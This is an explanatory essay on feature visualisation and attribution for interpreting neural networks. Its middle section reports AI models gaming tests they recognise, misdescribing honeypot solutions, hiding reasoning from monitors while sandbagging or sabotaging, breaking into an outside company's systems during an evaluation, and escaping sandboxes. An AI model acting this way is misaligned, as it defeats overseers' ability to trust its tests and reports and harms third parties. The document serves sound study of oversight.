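# Using feature visualisation and attribution to find out what a neural network computes

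## What it means to ask what a trained network computes

Feature visualisation and attribution are two methods in interpretability, the study of why trained models behave as they do. Feature visualisation shows what makes part of a neural network respond, using either an artificial input optimised to produce a strong response or the real inputs that produce the strongest responses. Attribution estimates how much a part of the network, or a part of the input, contributed to a particular result. Researchers developed both methods largely on image models and have since applied them to language models. They usually use these methods to find out what function a network has learned when nobody programmed that function into it.

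### How an input becomes an output

A neural network is a long calculation in layers. For example, a classifier might receive a photograph and score it for three classes, Labrador retriever, beagle and tabby cat. The photograph enters as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). The first layer computes new numbers from the pixels, each later layer computes numbers from the previous layer's output, and the last layer produces one number per class. Each number in a layer comes from a neuron and is called that neuron's activation for the photograph. Most neurons in an image classifier multiply each incoming number x by a weight w, add up the products and a constant b, and output the total, or zero if the total is negative.

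activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Without the cut at zero, which engineers call a ReLU, the stack of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum of pixels, which cannot recognise a dog.

Image networks apply the same detector at every position in the picture, so a layer's activations form a block with height, width and depth. Each step along the depth is a channel, which consists of one detector and its activations at all positions. Strictly, a neuron is one channel at one position. Researchers also study directions, which are weighted combinations of the neurons in a layer, such as twice one neuron plus half of another. A "unit" is any of these that someone has chosen to study.

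The class scores at the end of the network are called logits. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) suggests reading them as the evidence for each class. The softmax then turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Suppose the last layer of the dog-and-cat classifier draws on three units, with the following invented numbers for a photograph of a Labrador.

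| Unit | Activation | Weight to Labrador | Weight to beagle | Weight to tabby cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floppy ear | 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | −1 |
| Snout | 3 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Whiskers | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 |
| **Logit** | | **4.0** | **3.4** | **−1.4** |

The Labrador logit is 2 × 0.5 + 3 × 1 + 0 = 4, and the softmax gives Labrador 64 per cent, beagle 35 per cent and cat well under 1 per cent.

A gradient is the rate at which one quantity changes when another changes slightly. The gradient of the Labrador logit with respect to the floppy-ear unit is 0.5, the unit's weight, because the logit is a weighted sum that includes that unit. For a unit many layers back, the gradient depends on which later neurons output zero, so it differs from one photograph to the next.

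Researchers use the word "feature" loosely, but here it means a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as the presence of a drooping ear. Features and neurons need not match one to one. The image classifier GoogLeNet contains several floppy-ear detectors, and *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) found that they differ in the droopiness and length of the ear and in its surroundings. Other neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things.

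### Why nobody wrote down the steps

The table above labels its units "floppy ear" and "snout". A real network comes with no such labels, because its developers don't specify what each unit should detect. They choose the number and type of layers, gather examples with correct answers, and pick a rule for adjusting the weights, which start out random. The training program runs a photograph through the network, measures how far the output is from the right answer, computes the gradient of that error with respect to every weight, and shifts each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this over a very large number of examples. The network in Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, learned 1,000 classes from 1.2 million photographs.

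Once training ends, the weights are fixed, and they determine the network's output for every possible photograph. Anyone who has the weights can run the calculation and inspect every intermediate number. But the weights are a list of millions or billions of numbers, and whatever steps they carry out are implicit in that list. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of the field, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out that developers need only design the training process, and that in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

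The steps a network uses cannot always be guessed from its task. Edge detectors in the early layers of an image network are unsurprising, but Sharkey and colleagues collect cases where guessing fails. Image classifiers have recognised elephants by the texture of the hide more than by the shape of the animal, and fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. A small network similar to a language model learned to add numbers on a clock face, where 9 + 5 makes 2, using Fourier transforms, a mathematical method based on waves. Researchers recognised the method only afterwards. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a family of neurons in InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet) that respond to fine detail on one side of a patch and smooth colour on the other. These neurons help to find the edges of objects against a blurred background, which makes sense in hindsight, but Olah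 and colleagues had not anticipated it.

### Two halves of a unit's role

A neuron's activation is easy to read but nearly useless on its own. Google's 2018 blog post on *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* gives "neuron 538 fired a little bit" as a typical result. To interpret this, a researcher has to know what activates the neuron and how its activity affects later units and the output. Sharkey and colleagues describe a unit's functional role in terms of the causes of its activity, its effects, "or – preferably – both".

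Feature visualisation shows what causes a unit to activate. Suppose a researcher optimises images for the floppy-ear unit in the table and gets drooping ears every time, and suppose the photographs that activate it most are full of spaniels and hounds. The unit's name is then justified, but the images don't show how the unit affects the network's output. With an activation of 2, it adds 1 to the Labrador logit and 1.6 to the beagle logit, and subtracts 2 from the cat logit. If the researcher sets its activation to zero, the Labrador logit drops from 4 to 3, yet the *probability* of Labrador rises from 64 to 72 per cent, because the beagle logit drops by more. With these weights, the unit mostly separates dogs from cats and, between the two dogs, favours the beagle, so it would be misleading to describe a floppy ear as evidence for "Labrador".

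Attribution estimates how much a unit affects the output. A simple version multiplies the unit's activation by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation, which here gives 2 × 0.5 = 1 point of the Labrador logit. The calculation would be the same for a unit that responded to lawns or dog leads, if the training photographs happened to show Labradors with them. The fish classifiers are a real example of this problem. A large attribution to a unit would show that the unit mattered for the answer "fish", but not whether it responds to fins or fingers.

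The two methods overlap, because a researcher can also use attribution to trace a hidden unit's activation back to the pixels that caused it. Sharkey and colleagues accordingly list attribution among the tools for studying both causes and effects. These remain separate questions, even when researchers use the same tool to study both.

Language models illustrate this more clearly, because the text that activates a unit and the unit's effect on the output can seem to be about different subjects. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a unit that becomes active mainly on sentences about business and competition. Amplifying it shifted the model's output towards war. Together, these observations suggest that the unit promotes "war" in commercial and social settings, as in "trade war", "bidding war" or "culture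 war", so a label based on only one of them would be misleading.

They also measured how often this kind of mismatch matters, on thousands of units from four fairly small models. To test how well a description captured a unit's effect on output, they amplified the unit while the model continued an opening such as "I think", then did the same for two other units picked at random. They gave a second language model the three sets of text and a written description of the original unit. The description passed if the second model matched it to the right set, which would happen a third of the time by chance. For one group of units in Gemma-2, a small Google model, descriptions based only on activating inputs passed 49 per cent of the time, while descriptions based on the words a unit promotes passed 56.5 per cent of the time. Input-based descriptions did better on the other test, which was to predict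 which inputs activate the unit, and combined descriptions generally did best on both. The gap on the output test is real but not large, and even the better single method failed more than four times in ten. The result therefore supports describing both what activates a unit and what it promotes, but it doesn't suggest that a short phrase for each will be enough to establish what the unit does.

### Where the two methods came from

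The input side has the older literature. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, wanted a way of showing "what a unit computes" in any layer, and proposed to look for the input that activates it most:

x* = arg max h(θ, x), over all inputs x of a fixed overall size ‖x‖ = ρ

Here h is the unit's activation and θ stands for the fixed weights. In a method they called activation maximisation, they started from random pixels, computed the gradient of the activation with respect to the image, moved the image a small step in that direction, rescaled it and repeated until the activation stopped growing. On handwritten digits and on patches of natural images 12 pixels wide, most of nine random starts led to roughly the same pattern for a given unit. This surprised them, since nothing in the mathematics guarantees a single peak. With patches 20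 pixels wide, the results no longer agreed, and they suspected that the method had worked earlier because those inputs were so simple. Their formula is also narrower than the question they began with, because it finds what activates a unit most but leaves out the unit's effects on later layers.

Researchers were already interested in both halves of the question in late 2013. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) visualised the intermediate layers of an image classifier and, separately, removed layers to see how much each contributed to performance. A month later, Simonyan and colleagues presented an optimised image and an attribution method in the same paper, and derived both from the gradient of a class score with respect to the image.

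For the optimised image they chose a class c and searched for the image I that maximised

S_c(I) − λ‖I‖²

where S_c is the logit for the class and the second term, with a strength λ, holds down extreme pixel values. The procedure resembles training with the roles exchanged: the weights stay put and the image changes. They optimised the logit and avoided the probability, because an image can raise the probability of "Labrador" merely by lowering the scores of everything else. (The floppy-ear unit above shows the same trap from the other side.)

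For the attribution, they took a real photograph and computed the gradient of the class score with respect to its pixels once, without changing the image. A small change to a pixel with a large gradient would move the class score a lot. They plotted the size of the gradient at each pixel, taking the largest of the three colour values, to produce a heatmap over the photograph called a saliency map. They noted that earlier work had applied a similar technique to a different kind of classifier. Unlike the optimised image, which shows the class as the network represents it, a saliency map applies only to one photograph.

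That difference partly explains why the two lines then grew apart. According to Sharkey and colleagues, most attribution research tried to explain why a model made a particular decision, while feature visualisation came from an interest in how a model solves a whole class of problems. In 2017 Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert named the two as the major threads of interpretability research. In 2018 *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* combined them by applying attribution to hidden units that already had visualisations. The saliency maps of 2013 had related pixels directly to class scores, leaving out intermediate features such as ears.

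### The form of a finished claim

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve some other goal with it. By that standard, "this is a floppy-ear detector" is only the beginning of an answer. A complete answer for the invented classifier might read as follows. On photographs of dogs and cats similar to the training photographs, the unit is active when a drooping ear is visible and close to zero otherwise. Each point of activation adds 0.5 to the Labrador logit and 0.8 to the beagle logit, and subtracts 1 from the cat logit. This answer is wrong if editing the photograph to make the ear stand upright doesn't lower the activation, or if setting the activation to zero doesn't change the logits by the corresponding amounts.

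That last test cannot fail in the toy network because the unit feeds the logits directly. In a real network, the unit's effect passes through further layers, which also set negative values to zero, so a prediction about that effect can easily be wrong.

People most often leave out the range of inputs that a claim covers. A saliency map concerns one photograph, and an attribution graph, a rough counterpart for language models, traces the internal contributions for one prompt. A claim about a function has to cover inputs that nobody has tried yet, so it needs to state which inputs it applies to. *Zoom In* sets a good example with the curve detectors of InceptionV1, neurons that respond to curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels. It concludes that curves activate these neurons, that each neuron covers its own orientation, and that any other cause of activation must be rare or weak, though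 it does not claim to have ruled such causes out. It also reports that later units for circles and spirals use the curve detectors as expected. Finally, it describes how editing the weights could prove such a claim wrong, since someone who understands a group of connected units should be able to predict what the edit will change.

A more recent example covers a whole behaviour, though a tiny one. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes language models trained with most weights forced to zero, so that each neuron has few connections. One behaviour the researchers studied was closing a piece of quoted text in Python code, where the closing quote mark must match the opening one, single or double. They traced it to a handful of parts. Early neurons detect that a quote has opened and which type it is, and a later step copies the type forward to the point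 where the text ends. The claim covers only that task. When the researchers removed the rest of the model, the small circuit still closed the quotes correctly, and when they deleted the circuit's few connections, the model failed. OpenAI adds that these models are much smaller than its leading ones and that large parts of their computation remain unexplained.

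## Why more capable models make internal evidence more important

According to a well-known argument, testing a model by giving it tasks and looking at the results becomes less informative as models improve. Tests cover only a sample of the inputs that a model will receive. A more capable model is used in a wider range of situations, is better at telling a test from ordinary use, and can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. People also give capable models more access to computers and other systems, so a fault that the tests missed can do more damage. If this is right, evidence about a model's internal computation becomes more valuable as the model improves, although tracing even a small circuit takes a lot of work.

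### How the argument developed

In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), which applied attribution to visualised hidden units, Olah and colleagues suggested that people could use such displays to give feedback on how a model reaches its decisions, so that training would reward good reasons as well as good answers. They also warned that this would train the model to look right in the display, and that doing it carelessly could produce a model that fools its overseers. The warning applies to any inspection method, because a method used in training is no longer an independent check on the trained model.

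Evan Hubinger's post *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019) gives his interpretation of Olah's views after long discussions between them. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across most intellectual work.) The post presents interpretability partly as a way to audit a model before use and catch problems that nobody had thought to test for. It also reports Olah's conjecture that the simplest models are easy to interpret, while larger ones are harder because they lack the capacity for clean concepts and rely on confused ones. Stronger models would then become clearer as their concepts approached human ones, until somewhere around human level the concepts started to become alien. Whether larger vision models are easier to interpret is an empirical question, but the last stage of the conjecture is a problem for the safety argument, because internal evidence would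 become harder to obtain just as people needed it most.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei presents the argument as one about timing. Amodei runs Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. He argues that developers struggle to rule out behaviour they haven't yet seen because they don't design a model's mechanisms directly. Deceit is the hardest case because a deceptive model's outward behaviour is itself in doubt. Amodei compares testing for deceit through conversation to asking someone whether they are a terrorist, which might be informative but is clearly unreliable.

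Amodei expected interpretability to become a dependable diagnostic tool, an "MRI for AI", within five to ten years. He also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027, several years before he expected the full diagnostic tool. Amodei has a commercial interest in interpretability, and he wrote that Anthropic would try to gain an advantage from it. He also acknowledged that nobody had solid evidence of deception or power-seeking in real-world conditions. In April 2025, the case therefore rested mainly on what models might do later. Developers have since published measurements relevant to several steps in that argument.

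### Two functions that pass the same tests

Suppose a company is choosing between two AI assistants for approving invoices. Assistant A approves an invoice only if the supplier is on an approved list and the amount matches an order. Assistant B applies the same rule to invoices under £10,000 but approves everything above that. The company tests both on 5,000 past invoices, all under £10,000. Both give identical answers, so the company can't tell them apart from the results. But if someone submits an invoice for more than £10,000 with no matching order, only Assistant B will approve it.

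More testing helps, within limits. If testers draw n cases at random from the situations in which people will use the model, and the model fails in a share p of those situations, the chance of seeing no failures is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a model fails in 0.06 per cent of cases, a test of 5,000 cases will include at least one failure 95 per cent of the time. A test with no failures therefore makes any higher failure rate unlikely. But the rate could still be 0.06 per cent, which would mean 600 failures a day in a service that handles a million cases a day.

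The formula also assumes that the tests and the real cases come from the same pool. The company broke this assumption by accident when it left out large invoices. Suppose assistant B follows the rules whenever an invoice looks like part of a test and ignores them otherwise. The company could run ten times as many recognisable tests and still learn nothing about how B handles real invoices.

Reading B's computation would give a researcher another way to find the fault. Somewhere in the network, B must distinguish large amounts from small ones, or test invoices from real ones, and that distinction must affect its decision. A researcher who found the units that make this distinction would know which invoices to try next, and an ordinary test could then confirm the fault.

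### What changes as models improve

In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) introduced two versions of one underlying model, with stricter safeguards on Fable. Anthropic reports that the model formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, putting it into a form that a computer can check. Anthropic also claims that the model solved a clear majority of a set of research tasks representing about a month of unpublished academic work, according to a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

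Long tasks are expensive to repeat, and each action changes the situation the model faces next. A fault with an independent 1-in-10,000 chance of occurring at each step would appear in about 1 per cent of 100-step tests, but in about 63 per cent of 10,000-step jobs.

#### Models that recognise tests

Length makes testing harder, but testers can respond with more and longer tests. It is less clear what they should do about evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, because this can make its behaviour in tests systematically unrepresentative of ordinary use. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a September 2025 study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, found that a model's written reasoning mentioned being tested more often as one experimental training run progressed. It also found causal evidence that models act covertly less often when they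 are aware of being evaluated.

A model that recognises a test can also spoil it as a measure of ability. BrowseComp tests how well a model finds hard-to-locate information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model identified the test and decrypted its answers.

In those cases there were visible signs that the model recognised the test, but a model can also register that it is in a test without mentioning it. Anthropic used internal measurements to look for this. Its *System Card: Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), the safety document published with an earlier model, reports that about 29 per cent of transcripts from the main behavioural test suite showed signs that the model was considering whether it was in a test.

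*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes a stricter count that Anthropic used for Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge then scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal readouts connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. These figures aren't comparable with the earlier 29 per cent, because that count didn't require a link to a choice.

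However, a link between a model's awareness of being tested and its choice doesn't show whether that awareness made its behaviour better or worse. As cheema objects, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much awareness altered the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A model might notice a test in every transcript and still act exactly as it would in ordinary use.

A small experiment suggests that Fable 5.2, at least, does not always do so. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a honeypot, a task designed to tempt a model into cheating. Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when an extra line in the instructions identified the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line had little effect on Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57 per cent of runs without it and 53 per cent with it.

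Across an unfinished benchmark of such honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 per cent of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30 per cent. More troublingly, Fable 5.2 did cheat on a programming task with exploitable flaws, taken from a standard benchmark. It also described some of its honeypot solutions inaccurately, so a few cases of cheating at first looked like grader errors. The tentative conclusion was that Fable 5.2 overclaims and exploits weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5 does, and that the large improvement is confined to recognisable honeypots. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice chose the added line because it had looked the most telling in earlier experiments. If the finding holds up, it is a real case of the invoice problem, in which a better test score is little evidence of how a model behaves elsewhere.

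#### Reasoning that stays off the page

Many current models write a chain of thought, a text of intermediate reasoning, before they answer or act. Developers can read it, or have another model read it, to learn something about how the model reached a decision without examining its units. How much they learn depends on whether the text includes the reasoning that affected the decision.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over this reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI told it to avoid detection, Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations, and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks, without the monitors detecting it. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability"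 has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the description of the decline as "substantial" in the fuller model card. Forkast, a trade news site, reports that the measured rate of control over written reasoning was 16.1 per cent for Sol and 60.9 per cent for Astra.

OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from adversarial tests, in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. It found no evidence of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text, and infers that the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. That is some reassurance for now, but the risk could extend to more tasks as models become able to do more without writing down their reasoning.

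The same document reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol, meaning that it follows more closely what its developers and users intend. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. Astra may be better aligned, but to the extent that the flags depended on written reasoning, the lower number is weaker evidence of good behaviour than it would have been for Sol.

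Anthropic has seen a model leave gaps in its written reasoning without being asked to. The Mythos Preview system card describes a few rare training episodes in which internal measurements showed the model reasoning about how a grader would score its work, while its written reasoning did not mention this. A transcript with no visible problems can therefore omit reasoning that a safety reviewer would want to see.

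### When a fault reaches the outside world

In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data and had no part in the evaluation. (An agent is a model that uses software tools as well as producing text.) METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* summarises OpenAI's account that the models became focused on solving the evaluation and tried to reach information about it.

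METR concluded that the attack seemed to be aimed mainly at understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked, and less at stealing the answers. Either aim could have led to much the same break-in, but they call for different responses from a developer, because better protection for answer keys would not stop an agent trying to understand the scorer. Investigators can learn about aims from messages and written reasoning, as METR did, but that evidence gets worse if models leave more out of the text.

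Later models do better on tests of this kind. OpenAI drew on the incident to design an evaluation of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without production safeguards, and Astra never did. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate the model from other systems. Most of the scenarios could be solved only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 per cent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent.

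These are large improvements, and nothing in the published results shows that they are illusory. But Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 also said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being tested, and Anthropic accepts that this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict. We can't tell from the percentages alone whether the drop from 39 to 3.1 per cent reflects more respect for boundaries, recognition of this type of scenario, or some of each.

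Even a real drop wouldn't guarantee that total harm falls, because the expected loss depends on the failure rate multiplied by the number of uses and the cost of each failure. The rate in Anthropic's scenarios fell by a factor of about 13. If people responded by using the model 10 times as often, on systems where an unauthorised action cost twice as much, the expected loss would rise. (These scenarios set out to provoke escapes, so their rates are no guide to how often escapes occur in normal work.)

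### What critics dispute

The most practical objection is that developers can improve their behavioural methods with fewer resources than they would need to analyse a model's internals. This objection has considerable merit. The test of Fable 5.2 with and without one extra line needed no access to the model's internals, and it indicated changed behaviour more directly than the 43 per cent figure did. Developers can base tests on real tasks, as OpenAI did with its coding simulation. They can also monitor models in use, where it no longer matters whether the model can recognise a test. OpenAI now monitors Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever outside customers use it with tools.

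This is probably enough for faults that are common and leave visible results, and a circuit diagram would add little. It is less convincing for faults that are rare, concealed or very harmful the first time they occur. Monitoring catches a harmful action only once the model has begun it, and may miss reasoning that the model doesn't write down. Adding a line to the instructions that tells a model about a test shows how it then behaves, but not how it behaves when it already suspects one. Kumari reports Anthropic's view that its models may recognise evaluations more consistently than researchers believe, and may also understand the monitoring better. More realistic tests should help, but researchers need some way to detect a model's unexpressed suspicions to know whether it found the tests realistic.

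Other critics accept that behavioural tests are weak but doubt that interpretability is strong enough to make up for it. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, made this case in 2025 in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. Current methods make errors and leave much of a network unexplained, so finding no sign of deception doesn't rule it out. Nanda didn't expect behavioural methods to become highly reliable either, and he recommended interpretability as one of several layers of defence.

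The argument from capability can still hold despite Nanda's objection, because it doesn't require a reliable detector. Suppose that behavioural tests miss 20 per cent of serious faults and internal inspection misses 60 per cent. If the misses are independent, only 12 per cent of faults escape both, so even a poor inspection method reduces the number of missed faults by two-fifths. But the misses may not be independent. A fault that is well hidden in a model's behaviour might also be hard to identify inside the model, and in the worst case inspection would miss every fault that the tests had missed. Nanda's objection does rule out treating a clean inspection as proof of safety, which Amodei's comparison with an MRI scan might encourage.

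Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott went further in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, also from 2025. They argued that large networks, like other complex systems, may have no explanation short enough for a person to grasp, and that years of effort to explain them from their smallest parts had produced little of practical use. They preferred to start with patterns of activity spread across many neurons and study how these relate to behaviour. Such patterns would still be internal evidence, so the disagreement is about the level at which researchers should look for it, and it affects funding. *Reverse engineering*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research that lists both critiques, estimates that this line of work occupies the equivalent of 100 to 200 full-time people.

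### Whether these two methods can supply the evidence

Feature visualisation and attribution may not provide the internal evidence that researchers need. Suppose that one unit in Assistant B responds to amounts over £10,000 and pushes the decision towards approval. Its activation is zero on all 5,000 test invoices, so attribution that multiplies activation by gradient gives it a contribution of zero each time. This is correct for those invoices but doesn't help researchers find the fault. If researchers apply attribution only to tests that never trigger a behaviour, they will miss that behaviour just as the tests did.

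Feature visualisation has a better chance of finding the fault, because a researcher can search for an input that activates the unit responsible even if no such input appeared in the tests. But the researcher must first pick out that unit. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model of 2024, and that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. The fault could also be spread across many units, each with a description that seems harmless.

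Some ways of looking inside a model use neither feature visualisation nor attribution. One is a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to predict some property, such as whether the model is in a test. A successful probe would support the case for internal evidence, but it wouldn't explain the computation. Feature visualisation and attribution aim to explain it, so we need to judge them by their own results, starting with whether the pictures of what a unit responds to are accurate.

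## Showing what a unit responds to

Feature visualisation can use either inputs optimised to activate a unit or the real examples in a collection that activate it most strongly. An optimised image can reveal a response that nothing in the collection would trigger, but it can also contain patterns that have little to do with how the unit responds to photographs. In the experiments that have compared the two, real photographs helped people understand a unit's behaviour at least as much as optimised images did.

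### Optimising an image

A researcher first chooses a quantity to maximise. Maximising a single neuron usually produces a pattern in only one part of the image, because most neurons in an image network receive input from only part of it. Maximising a channel means maximising its average activation over all positions, which tends to fill the image with copies of one pattern. For a direction, the objective is a weighted sum of several neurons' activations, and for a class it is the logit. Vision transformers need a slightly different definition of a channel because they divide the image into patches and represent each patch as a list of numbers. In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) took the number at the same position in every patch's list and combined these values over all the patches.

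As in the activation maximisation of 2009, a program then starts from random noise and repeatedly moves the image x a small step along the gradient of the chosen activation a:

x ← x + η · ∂a/∂x

Here η sets the size of the step, which Zhu and Cangelosi repeat 1,000 times.

If nothing else constrains the image, the result usually looks like coloured static, even though it activates the unit strongly. This is partly because many tiny changes to an image can add up to a large change in activation. A colour image 224 pixels square contains 150,528 numbers. Suppose that changing any one of them by 1, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, changes the activation by only 0.0001. Changing them all in the direction that raises the activation would add about 15. A viewer would barely notice the difference, but it might raise the activation at least as much as a visible feature such as a drooping ear would.

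The gradient also tends to have large high-frequency components, meaning that it changes sharply between neighbouring pixels, whereas brightness and colour in photographs mostly change gradually. Following the gradient therefore builds up a fine-grained pattern that photographs don't contain. The network's sensitivity to such patterns also explains adversarial examples, which are images altered very slightly to make a network misclassify them.

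To avoid this, researchers subtract a regulariser, a general form of the penalty that Simonyan and colleagues put on extreme pixel values:

x* = arg max [a(x) − λR(x)]

R(x) is a penalty for how unnatural the image is by some criterion, and λ sets the penalty's weight. Three candidate images for the floppy-ear unit might be static with an activation of 40 and a penalty of 30, a drooping ear with an activation of 15 and a penalty of 2, and plain grey with zero for both. If λ is 0, the static scores highest. If λ is 1, the ear scores highest, with 13 to the static's 10. If λ is 8, the ear's score falls to −1 and the grey image scores highest, with 0. Any λ between about 0.9 and 7.5 produces the ear, but the researcher can't tell from the formula where that range lies for a real unit. In practice, researchers choose λ partly by which images look right, so their expectations can affect the picture.

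### What each remedy does and costs

One kind of regulariser penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, and a cruder version blurs the image slightly after every step. Both remove static, but they also suppress real edges, as Fel, Boissin and colleagues point out in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023), and many units respond to edges. Some researchers have instead used a filter that smooths flat areas and keeps edges. Others reduce the high frequencies in the gradient rather than in the image, so a fine pattern can still build up if the gradient consistently pushes the image towards it.

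Another remedy is to shift, rotate and rescale the image by small random amounts before each step. The program then maximises the average activation over all these transformations τ:

x* = arg max E_τ[a(τ(x))]

Static activates a unit only if its pixels line up exactly with the network's detectors, so a shift of a few pixels destroys the effect, while an ear stays recognisable after the same shift. Deeper networks need more and stronger transformations. However, strong rotations remove anything that depends on an exact angle, which can make a unit look less specific than it is.

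A third approach changes what the program adjusts. The Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, each of which stretches across the whole picture. The program can optimise the strengths and positions of these waves, z, with a set of weights w that boosts the slow ones, and convert the result back into pixels:

x* = F⁻¹(z* ⊙ w)

Each step now changes broad areas of the picture together, so large shapes form early. The search can still end at a noisy image, but is less likely to. In 2017, Olah and colleagues combined this approach with about a dozen random transformations, and the combination became the standard method.

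Feature visualisation that relies on transforming the image stops working on deep modern networks, however many transformations researchers add. Fel and colleagues used it to make ten images for each of 1,000 classes with a vision transformer, and found that the images had far more energy in the high frequencies than the training photographs did. They didn't see this in older networks such as VGG.

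The most realistic pictures come from a learned image prior, usually a second network trained on photographs to generate new ones. The program searches only the images this generator can produce, but nobody can tell which parts of the resulting picture come from the unit and which from the generator. If the training photographs rarely showed a dog's ear without the rest of the dog, the generator might draw the whole dog even if the unit responds only to the ear.

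### Several optimised images, and real ones

A single optimised image shows only one thing that activates a unit. To find others, a program can optimise several images at once and add a reward D for differences between them:

a(x₁) + … + a(xₙ) + μD(x₁, …, xₙ)

For one unit in GoogLeNet, the single image looked like the top of a dog's head. Some of the images in a diverse set had no eyes, but they shared the texture of fur. The unit also responded to a photograph of a spoon whose texture and colour resembled dog fur, which supported the broader reading. The reward for difference can also introduce details unrelated to the unit because they make the images less alike.

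Finding real examples is simpler. A program runs many photographs through the network, records the unit's activation for each one, and sorts them. No regulariser is involved, and every image is natural. The weakness is that things occur together in photographs. A dog's eyes nearly always appear with the rest of its face, so the top photographs for an eye detector and a face detector may look the same. An optimised image can separate the two, at least in principle. A sensible procedure is to form a hypothesis from both kinds of image, then look for photographs that would prove it wrong, such as drooping ears on rabbits, or spaniels with their ears out of view. (Editing the photograph is a stricter test.)

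### Newer ways of producing the images

The method in the 2023 paper by Fel and colleagues, called MACO, replaces the penalty with a fixed constraint. Every wave in the Fourier description has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests fall. MACO sets each magnitude to its average over a large set of photographs and optimises only the phases:

z = r·e^(iφ), with r fixed and φ optimised

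People recognise objects mainly from the phases. Fixing the magnitudes prevents high-frequency noise from building up, removes the need to choose λ, and makes two kinds of random alteration enough. Fel and colleagues reported that MACO produced better images than the standard method, and on larger networks. But the constraint gives every MACO image the same mix of coarse and fine detail, whether the unit responds to narrow stripes or open sky.

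*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) tested class images on the same network used to optimise them. ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, assigned only 29 per cent of the MACO images to the intended class, although each image had been optimised to raise that class's logit. Other features in the images apparently raised the logits of other classes even more.

VITAL adjusts an image to match the activations produced by reference photographs, rather than to maximise an activation. The photographs show either a class or patches that strongly activate a hidden unit. VITAL records their activations in several layers, then adjusts the image until each channel has a similar spread of activations. Suppose that a channel for ears has activations of 0, 0, 1 and 5 at four positions in a typical reference photograph, and 4, 5, 5 and 5 in an optimised image crowded with ears. VITAL sorts both lists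 and averages the squared differences, which gives a loss of 14.25. An image with a single ear would have a loss near zero wherever the ear was, because sorting discards the positions. That may be one reason why VITAL, like competing methods, has difficulty with complex spatial arrangements.

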